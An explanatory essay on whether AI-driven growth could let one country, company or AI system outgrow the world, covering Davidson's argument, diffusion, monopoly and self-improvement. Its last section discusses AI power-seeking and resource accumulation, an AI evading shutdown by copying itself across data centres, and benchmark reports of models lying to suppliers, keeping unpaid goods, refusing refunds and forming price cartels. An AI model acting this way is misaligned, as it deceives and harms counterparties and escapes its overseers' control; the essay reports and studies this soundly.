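Under superexponential growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson expects this to begin once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the intellectual work people can, and robots that can do the physical work. Today a country can spend its output on more machines but cannot manufacture more workers to run them. After AGI, it could manufacture AI and robot workers and spend their output on making still more. Some would do research, so technology would also improve faster.

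Davidson illustrates this with a simple formula for an economy's output after t years:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is the economy's output at the start, and k measures how much size speeds up growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the world consists of two blocs that don't trade with or copy each other. One produces 60 and the other 40, and k is 0.001. The larger bloc starts growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%.

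| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula breaks down soon after that, giving the larger bloc infinite output eight months into the seventeenth year. Real growth has to level off earlier, because factories take time to build and energy and raw materials are limited.

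A lead can become overwhelming even if growth levels off at a much slower pace. Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both are growing at 3% a year. The smaller country is then about 14 years behind. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the larger economy 128 times the size of the smaller one.

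The smaller bloc in the table still almost triples its output in 16 years, so being outgrown does not in itself make anyone poorer.

### More than half of everything

Davidson first considers the objection that countries trade, so the unit that grows is the trading bloc rather than the country. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own. That share also gives it a strong bargaining position in trade talks, because it can refuse a deal and still pull ahead.

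Davidson draws on the industrial revolution to argue that a lead in AI could take one country past half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces $1 of output for every $3 produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce $8 for every $3, or about 73% of the total. The same calculation would take China from a fifth of world output to two thirds. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race that followed.

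The British comparison only weakly supports this. Britain's rise took four centuries. It began with a tiny share of the world's output, so it could grow by selling to a world many times its size. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output has far less room to grow that way. Britain also never came close to producing half the world's output, and other countries copied its machines and railways.

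An alliance might more easily produce over half of world output. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%. But a majority that small would take a very long time to grow into a dominant share. In the two-bloc example, the larger bloc starts with 60% of world output and reaches 90% once world output has grown about elevenfold. If it started with 50.5%, world output would have to grow about 220-fold, and growth might well level off before then. The allies would also have to stay together throughout.

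### The price of leaving

The formula treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs thousands of different goods, and no country makes them all. For example, the United States could not produce advanced chips for long without machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what its suppliers know.

Davidson replies that a country might accept this loss. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so. It could also withdraw gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. If output was already doubling every year or faster, the country would soon make up the loss. Or it could use the threat of leaving to negotiate a deal that avoided the loss and still let it pull ahead.

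This works only if the leader loses no larger a share of its output than the others do. If a break cut the larger bloc's output from 60 to 20 and the smaller bloc's from 40 to 20, the lead would be gone. Even an equal proportional loss could delay the leader by decades if growth had not yet sped up much. In the two-bloc example, if both blocs' output fell to a third at the start and had to grow back from there, the larger one would take about 47 years to reach 90% instead of 16.

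### Copying is easier than inventing

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is technological diffusion, the spread of inventions to people who copy, buy or steal them. Countries behind the frontier can use discoveries that the leading country had to make for itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier to build.

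A government that wanted to stop its country's technology from spreading abroad would have to restrain its own companies. Suppose an American firm can earn 10 by selling a robot to a German manufacturer, and German engineers who take the robot apart learn enough to add 30 to Germany's output. The American firm will make the sale, because it loses nothing when other Germans learn from the robot. To protect the country's lead, the American government would have to block the sale, making both countries poorer. It would also have to block a vast number of other profitable sales, and many Americans would object to shutting out friendly democracies.

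Geography also makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn a great deal by directing production in places like Germany. The first advanced robots might be built there, and would then build the next generation there too. If several AI companies competed for the work, German factory owners might keep most of the gains. An AI company with no competitors could charge much more, and might eventually buy the factories too.

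Current American policy both restricts and promotes technology exports. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, and in June 2026 it briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. But the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they would also help those countries grow and learn. Davidson's route to outgrowing the world would require the United States to hold back much of what this strategy would sell. He thinks this would most likely happen if America and its allies extended the chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the government might also try this route.

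Some commenters on the essay argued that diffusion would be much weaker after AGI than Davidson assumes. Spies and reverse engineers work at human speed, so if AI made the leader's technology advance a hundred times faster, anything rivals copied would be obsolete by the time they could make it. Fewer secrets would also leak if AI systems replaced the people who now know them.

A delay matters more when the leader is growing faster. If growth is 3% a year, the leader's economy is about 1.5% larger than that of an otherwise identical follower that stays six months behind. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is 41% larger, and if output doubles every month, it is 64 times the size.

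Davidson answered that other countries would also have capable AI, either their own or bought from American companies, and that it could speed up copying just as it sped up invention. Copiers also have a finished product to take apart, which the inventor did not. But he accepted that AI six months behind the best might be too weak to help them catch up while progress was extremely fast. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether anyone else gets comparable AI in time, which nobody yet knows.

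### Who would be outgrown next?

If a majority can outgrow a minority, the same thing can happen again within the majority. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc, much as the poorer players in Jordan's pillage games defend each other because they know they could be next.

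Davidson gives four reasons why this might not hold a bloc back. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that would not later unite some of them against the others. AI might let them make binding promises never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop any part of it from breaking away. He finds the reasons involving ideology and government the most convincing.

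The argument from government assumes that the government stays stronger than its richest companies and citizens. If the government depended on one AI company for most of its tax revenue and no longer needed its citizens' work, it might not be able to stop that company from outgrowing the rest of the country next.

### Would growth really speed up that much?

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast American growth in a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. If the rest of the world grew at 2.5%, the United States would need about 113 years at that rate to go from a quarter of world output to half.

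The economists expected growth to stay close to past trends, citing slow adoption, ageing populations, possible shortages of infrastructure and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. They were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about their overall forecasts. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than of how soon it would arrive.

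*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) criticizes economists for mostly avoiding the question by assuming that AI will stay limited. That is unfair to the economists in the survey, who forecast modest growth even when asked to assume very capable AI. But the survey's rapid scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, and it did not include machines doing all the work.

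Binder does assume that machines do all the work. He used American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculated how fast such an economy could expand if it put as much output as possible into copying itself. He found that it would double about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half. Growth would start more slowly, with total production taking several years to double, because there are few robots today and few machines to build them.

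Binder responds to the worry about bottlenecks with an example in which people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He measures physical output rather than GDP because he expects machine-made goods to become extremely cheap. This means his results are not directly comparable with the economists' forecasts, and a country could pull far ahead in producing steel and drones while its GDP grew more slowly.

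Binder's calculation also suggests another way to outgrow the world, which is to start first. He assumes that technology doesn't improve, so his automated economy doubles at a steady pace, and two countries that started together would keep their relative sizes. A country with a two-year head start at full speed would double its output twice, to four times its starting level. If the United States did this while the rest of the world didn't grow, its output would rise from a third of everyone else's combined to four thirds. That is 57% of the world total, which would give it the majority that Davidson's argument requires.

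AI that falls short of replacing workers would have much smaller effects. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one that separated industrialising countries from the rest, but leaves AGI out of its analysis. The estimates it collects for more limited AI range from about a 1% to a 45% increase in output, some over about a decade and others over the long run. If the United States gained the full 45% and other countries gained nothing, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%.

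The Council's other figures show that the United States leads by a wide margin in spending but a much smaller one in results. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, which came second. Only seven countries had models among the world's best 200, but the last of them, Israel, was just 11 months behind the United States. Use of AI has spread even more widely. Middle-income countries accounted for half of it in 2024, though low-income countries, which often lack reliable electricity, accounted for less than 1%. So far, the main gap seems to be between the countries that can use AI and those that cannot, rather than between one country and all the others.

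### Nine months to outbuild the world

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which would eventually give it nearly all the world's capacity for intellectual work. It would then need factories, robots and power stations, because intellectual work produces only part of what an economy makes. Davidson puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy most of that, so it would have to build machines that built more machines.

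He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival develops comparable AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $2 trillion after one month, $4 trillion after two and $512 trillion after nine. That is more than everyone else has, provided they add little in the meantime. If its capital doubled only once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion.

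Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrived. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar estimate for robots building more robots with today's physical technology, and notes that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Binder's figure of about a year also makes a monthly doubling look unlikely, though he expects new technology to speed up growth eventually. The company would also have to keep its monopoly on frontier AI and persuade governments not to intervene, despite their strong security reasons for intervening. Davidson therefore called the scenario plausible but unlikely.

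It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse any sale that would help others catch up, but the company would need other firms' help to build quickly. ASML, for example, could hold out for a large share of the gains if it expected a second company to have similar AI within six months, because it could wait and deal with that company instead. If the first company could keep rivals back for years, waiting would be a much worse alternative for ASML.

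Davidson later revised the essay to say that he had made the company's task look too hard. He had used the speed at which machines could multiply just after AGI, but now thinks he should have used the speed after a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software. By then the company would have much more capable AI and would have had longer to design robots that multiply quickly. In a discussion of the essay, he said he would still bet against the company but thought its chances were better than he had first believed.

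### Sunlight that nobody owns

A country that outgrew the world through better technology might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of what technology could do, its growth would slow and other countries could catch up. Suppose a country with 60% of the Earth's land, minerals and energy produces 90% of world output because it has better technology. When everyone has the same technology, its share might fall to about 60%.

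Davidson argues that the leading country could stay dominant after others caught up in technology by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on the planet. If the country claimed space resources in proportion to its 90% share of output, it would keep about that share. *How to make the future better* warns that a company could make a temporary lead permanent in the same way.

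It is less clear whether space could give a country a dominant lead it did not already have. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of what was available, and the others would have good reason to resist if it tried to take more. A Forethought podcast discusses some possible advantages of arriving first: the best orbits are scarce, early arrivals get more chances to learn from failure, and equipment made in space does not have to be launched from Earth. If these advantages were large enough, a modest lead on Earth could turn into control of nearly everything beyond it. Davidson leaves open whether they would be that large.

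A country that claimed nearly all the resources nobody owns and kept others out would, by Zimmerman's test, remove alternatives those others could have had, even though claiming unowned resources looks less like coercion than driving a competitor out of business does. If it then offered them energy on harsh terms, its position would be much like that of the trader who cornered the market in penicillin. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends starting work now on a legal framework for property claims in space. Countries might find it easier to agree on one while none of them knows who will reach space resources first.

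## Is AI development heading towards a single winner?

Davidson's scenario of a company that outbuilds the world begins with that company holding a monopoly on frontier AI, which no company has now. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each arguably had the world's best model at some point in the past few years, and cheaper competitors follow a few months behind. One company might still pull far ahead if AI speeds up AI research, or if AI workers remove the limits that have kept firms from growing indefinitely.

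### Twelvefold growth from a small base

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and about twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2025 (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*). At the end of October, its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion.

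OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by early March, when Anthropic was still catching up, according to a report cited in Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). That figure is too old to compare directly with Anthropic's latest.

Goldstein and Salib put world output at about $110 trillion a year. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate is about 0.07% of that. Google takes in more than $400 billion a year from all its businesses, which is less than 0.4%. These percentages overstate the companies' shares of world output, because revenue includes money that they pass on to suppliers, while world output counts only the value that each business adds.

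If Anthropic's revenue kept growing twelvefold a year, it would exceed today's world output within three years, so growth has to slow. It has already slowed to 45% a quarter, or a little over fourfold a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes that the company warns of a sharp slowdown in its own filing. Slower growth could be dangerous for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its commitments to purchases and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About half of that is due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, which the company cannot pay from its present revenue.

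### When better AI helps to build better AI

Amodei wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues worked out how strong this effect would have to be for AI progress to speed up by itself in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing it takes to train an AI of a given ability. Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same chips, and more capable AI helps researchers find still better algorithms. But new ideas usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

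Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient. To keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, researchers have to add twice as much to it each year as before. If their better AI lets them add only 74% more, growth slows and eventually fades. If it lets them add 130% more, growth speeds up even with no extra people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

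To judge which case applies today, they measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI. On their figures, raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms about 15% more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so they assume that 15% more effort yields 15% more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents arrived.

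Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. However, the gap between their 9% estimate and the threshold is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite suggests, their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. But research effort may also have grown much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also uncertain, because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. Technical workers in one survey reported that it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic has reported a roughly fourfold gain.

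An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes costing 50 each, and AI cuts the cost of one of them to 1. The total falls from 100 to 51, and further progress on the cheaper process can save at most 1 more. AI might also become far better at optimising code without becoming much better at the things most customers pay for.

A self-sustaining loop would not by itself produce a single winner, since every leading company would have one. The leader would gain most if its rivals could not get similar AI soon afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better models. They think this is plainly happening already. But AI companies raise much of their money from investors, so a company with weaker sales can keep up as long as investors believe in it. In early 2026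 the leading companies were still making large losses, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to heavy spending on research and growth.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A company with the best AI could run thousands of copies of it as researchers. These copies would achieve little if testing each new idea took many chips and the company had none to spare. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence on this in the past spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

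Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing and researchers can replace each other, laboratories should have responded by using much more computing per researcher, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with a 2.6% rise in computing per researcher. A response above 1% means that plenty of computing can make up for a shortage of researchers, and vice versa.

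But the models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best model needed more computing each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, their estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Suppose a company gets ten times as many researchers, in the form of AI, but no more chips. If researchers and chips matter equally, its research effort rises about 4.6-fold under the first estimate and not at all under the second.

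Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right. They had only 27 observations, one for each laboratory in each year. They also assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption is a particular problem for the second model because it fixes in advance how many large experiments a laboratory can run.

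If chips turn out to be indispensable, a company could not get far ahead of its rivals just by having cleverer AI. It would have to outspend them on computing, which is slower and easier for others to notice. That would still favour a rich company, but several rich companies are buying chips today.

### Why firms stop growing

Even a company with a large lead would normally have trouble running the whole economy, because big organisations are hard to manage. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, models what happens if AI removes this limit.

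They distinguish competence, which is how well a worker does a task, from coordination, which is how well workers build on each other's efforts. As a firm grows, its workers can specialise, which makes each of them more productive. They also spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand work over and pursue their own careers. At some size the second effect outweighs the first. In the paper's main example, the size at which output per worker is highest is

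best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the workers' average coordination score. Competence does not appear in the formula. More competent workers produce more in a firm of any size, but they do not change which size is best. The table applies the formula to several scores. It also gives the effect of doubling a workforce that is already very large.

| Coordination score | Extra output from doubling a large workforce | Best firm size |
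|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (low estimate for today's AI teams) | 39% | 2 |
| 0.68 (high estimate for today's AI teams) | 60% | 4 or 5 |
| 0.75 (human specialists in the example) | 68% | 6 |
| 0.97 (human coordinators in the example) | 96% | 57 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 174 |
| 1.05 | 107% | No limit |

The sizes are only illustrative, since Imas and colleagues chose 1.75 to make the example work. The important threshold is 1. Above it, doubling the workforce more than doubles output, so one large firm can always undercut two smaller ones. As the market grows, almost all production ends up in one giant firm. Smaller firms can survive in niches with too few customers for a large firm to benefit from its size.

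AI might cross the threshold because copies of one model can share everything they know, hand over unfinished work without losing any detail and pursue the same goal. So far they coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents made sequential planning 39% to 70% worse. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to teamwork between agents. But the scores in the table probably understate the value of AI teams, because they don't measure how much faster a team can finish.

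If AI keeps improving at tasks faster than at teamwork, firms may get smaller before they get larger. Start-ups built around AI already employ about 25% fewer people than similar firms of the same age.

Firms also shrink again when the coordination score is well above the threshold. Suppose customers will buy 1,000 units, and a firm's output equals its number of agents raised to the power of the coordination score. At a score of 1.1 the firm needs about 534 agents, but at 1.5 it needs only 100. Lower prices would raise sales, but beyond some point the increase would be too small to keep all the agents busy. The firm with 100 agents can still be dominant, because it serves the whole market.

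The giant firm in the model has almost no market power. Any firm can rent the same AI at the same price, and an outsider that could serve everyone better could replace the giant, so the giant only breaks even. It might therefore be a law firm or a manufacturer. A real AI developer, however, could keep the models that coordinate best for its own use, leaving outsiders without the AI they would need to compete. Imas and colleagues stress that they are describing scenarios rather than making forecasts. They expect regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid contracts to prevent such extreme concentration in practice.

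### Is one supplier cheaper than several?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. Water pipes are the usual example, since a second network under the same street would double the cost without supplying any more water. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) thought the market for the most capable AI models would tend towards natural monopoly, although they expected intense competition among less capable ones. In later work Korinek described fierce competition between the leading companies but warned that economies of scale could still tip the market towards one of them. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make a similar case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

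People who expect a single winner give two main reasons. First, training a model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the company with the most customers can spread the training cost over more people than its rivals can. Second, more customers generate more data, which can improve the model and attract still more customers.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training is not expensive compared with what the market will pay. Their rough figures for OpenAI in 2025 are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and $13 billion in revenue. If two companies had each trained a model and split the customers evenly, each would have spent $3.5 billion and taken in $6.5 billion. Together they would have spent $7 billion where one company would have spent $6 billion, so this is still a natural monopoly by the textbook definition. But the extra cost is small enough for both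 to make money, which supports their broader claim that there is room for several companies. The figures leave out most research spending, and training has since become more expensive, so the argument holds only as long as revenue keeps up.

They also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million a year later and $12.5 million after two years. DeepSeek reported an even steeper drop. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much stronger one for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Computing also has diminishing returns, so a company can train a model nearly as good as the best for far less. Prices have fallen as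 a result. In 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its best model from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens.

Goldstein and Salib point out that companies now improve their models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which does not require data from many customers. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became sycophantic. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for two models because each is better at some things.

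Being first has not guaranteed success. In 2017 Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google also had the money and the computers, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045, in a world economy of $672 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each makes $100 billion in profit, and most of the gains go to other people. Goldstein and Salib still expect these companies to be "immensely powerful". They leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and accept that a company that dominated one of those markets might capture the gains instead.

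### How closely open-weight models follow

Much of this argument depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Goldstein and Salib put the gap at about six months, and developers such as Meta and DeepSeek keep releasing new models, many of them free. A leading company can therefore charge monopoly prices only for what its newest models can do that the free ones cannot.

This estimate compares only models that the public can use, so it would understate the lead of a company that kept a stronger model for its own research. Even a short lead can be valuable commercially. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when customers could have had a slightly older level of ability much more cheaply, so many of them evidently think the last few months of progress are worth paying for.

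Governments also have a reason to keep several suppliers in business. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government with only one capable AI supplier would have no leverage over it. It interprets the American government's exclusion of Anthropic and simultaneous agreement with OpenAI as a deliberate way of keeping that leverage. The government may have had other motives, but it could exclude Anthropic without losing access to capable AI only because it had another supplier.

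Even a few competitors greatly reduce a firm's market power. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model in which equal firms each decide how much to sell, given what the others sell. Market power in this model is proportional to one divided by the number of firms. Going from one firm to four removes three quarters of a monopoly's market power, while going from ten to 25 removes much less. By the same formula, a leader that eliminated its last rival would double its market power, while eliminating one of ten rivals would hardly change it.

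### What Amodei did or did not say

According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026 that several people he trusted had told him Amodei was so confident in AI and in Anthropic's lead that he thought every other private company might eventually disappear. Baker took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the American government, who could use very powerful AI. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a host of the podcast and President Trump's former AI adviser, pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it.

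Baker's account is second-hand, and only a recording or a named witness could settle what Amodei said. Even a recording would show only what he expected, which could turn out to be wrong.

In the argument that followed, Amodei blamed concentration on the cost of computing. He thinks open-weight models only partly solve the problem, because people still need computing to run them. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that he had already said in February that power was concentrating in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of spending on training.

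Sacks thinks regulation is the greater danger. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". He accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open-weight developers. He also argues that requiring a regulator to approve each model would cause long delays that China would not impose.

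Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he accepts that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The car industry is concentrated, but he doesn't think regulation is the main reason.

The record so far fits Amodei's explanation better, because only a few companies had reached the frontier while the United States had almost no federal rules on AI. But Sacks is mainly warning about rules that do not exist yet. If a government began to require approval for new models, he would expect small and open-weight developers to release fewer of them while the largest companies continued much as before. If the exemptions work as Amodei says, developers below the thresholds should notice little difference. If the cost of computing is the main cause of concentration, more companies should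 reach the frontier when lower chip prices make it cheaper to get there, whatever the rules are.

Amodei also said that concentration need not leave only one or a few companies. That claim would look wrong if open-weight models fell years behind the leading models, if one company kept the best model through several generations, and if that company could then raise its prices without losing customers. In 2026, open-weight models are still months behind.

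## Could an AI system itself be the actor that accumulates?

A company that wins the race for frontier AI benefits only while the AI does what the company wants. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) point out that experts who expect the first developer of superintelligent AI to dominate the world assume that the developer could control it. Other experts expect people to lose control of it, in which case the actor that outgrows its rivals might be the AI itself.

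Most of the mechanisms that turn wealth into power would work for an AI too. A worker's wage depends on what she could earn elsewhere, whether her employer is a person or an AI. A legislator offered $1.1 million for a pivotal vote needs to know only whether the buyer will pay. But an AI would need a reason to accumulate wealth and a way to keep it.

### Why very different goals might all call for money

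In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including resources. A system that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips could both do more with extra computers and electricity. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described resources as an instrumental goal, meaning something an agent pursues because it helps achieve its other goals, whatever they are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, add that AI systems particularly need computing, because they cannot run without it.

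Alexander Turner and his co-authors formalized the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent has to choose between two paths. The left one leads to a single outcome, such as shutdown, while the right one lets it choose later among three others. If each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1, the best one is equally likely to be any of them, so an agent that always makes the best choice would go right for 75% of possible goals. If there were 99 outcomes on the right, it would do so for 99% of them.

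Turner's team measures the power of a position roughly by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In the example, the left path is worth 1/2 on average and the right path 3/4. They proved that in a broad class of decision problems, an optimal agent would choose the side with more options for most goals. Money fits this pattern because $1,000 can buy anything $10 can and much more.

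But an agent can keep its own options open without taking away anyone else's. The example also assumes that gaining more options has no drawbacks. Gathering money takes time and may provoke resistance, so an agent with a small task to finish by noon may have no reason to gather much of it.

A more basic objection is that the theorem is about optimal agents, and training need not produce one. Developers also don't choose goals at random, so a tendency that holds for most possible goals may not hold for the goals training instils. Turner himself later argued that rewarding a system during training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, without necessarily making the system pursue reward. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal agents, provided that changing their goals readily changes what they do. This weakens the objection about optimality but doesn't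 establish which goals trained systems have.

### How an AI differs from a firm

An AI needs only enough computing to run a second copy of itself, whereas a firm that wants to double its staff has to recruit and train people. The copies might one day also coordinate better than a large firm's departments. An AI also has no household to support. At a return of 10% a year, an investor who spends half the income would see a fortune grow a little over fourfold in 30 years, while an AI that reinvested everything would see its fortune grow more than 17-fold. Its advantage over a firm would be smaller, because firms can also reinvest their profits, and the AI would have to pay for its own computing.

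An AI also has serious disadvantages. The law does not let it own property in its own name, and Delaware, where many American companies register, requires company directors to be human. An AI could ask a person to hold its money, but that person could keep it.

An AI system also needs people or machines to do physical work. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, describes seven vending machines it had installed in the offices of AI and related firms. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but relied on Andon Labs' staff to do jobs such as restocking for a fee. Finally, an AI runs on hardware that other people can switch off. It could reduce this risk by running copies in several data centres, if it could pay for them all.

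An AI might not need to own anything to accumulate power if people put it in charge of what they own. The East India Company belonged to its shareholders, but some of its employees in Bengal used its power to enrich themselves. An AI manager whose decisions nobody checked could likewise use a company's money for its own ends.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine over a long period, partly because many dangerous AI scenarios require an AI to acquire capital. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs. But every model failed badly in some runs, for example by forgetting orders or misreading delivery schedules, and rarely recovered.

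*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. The agent searches for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's site. Some suppliers try to exploit it, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts. In a competitive version, called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade or cooperate.

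The table gives average balances from solo runs, and some of the conduct reported, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
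| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; never joined a cartel |

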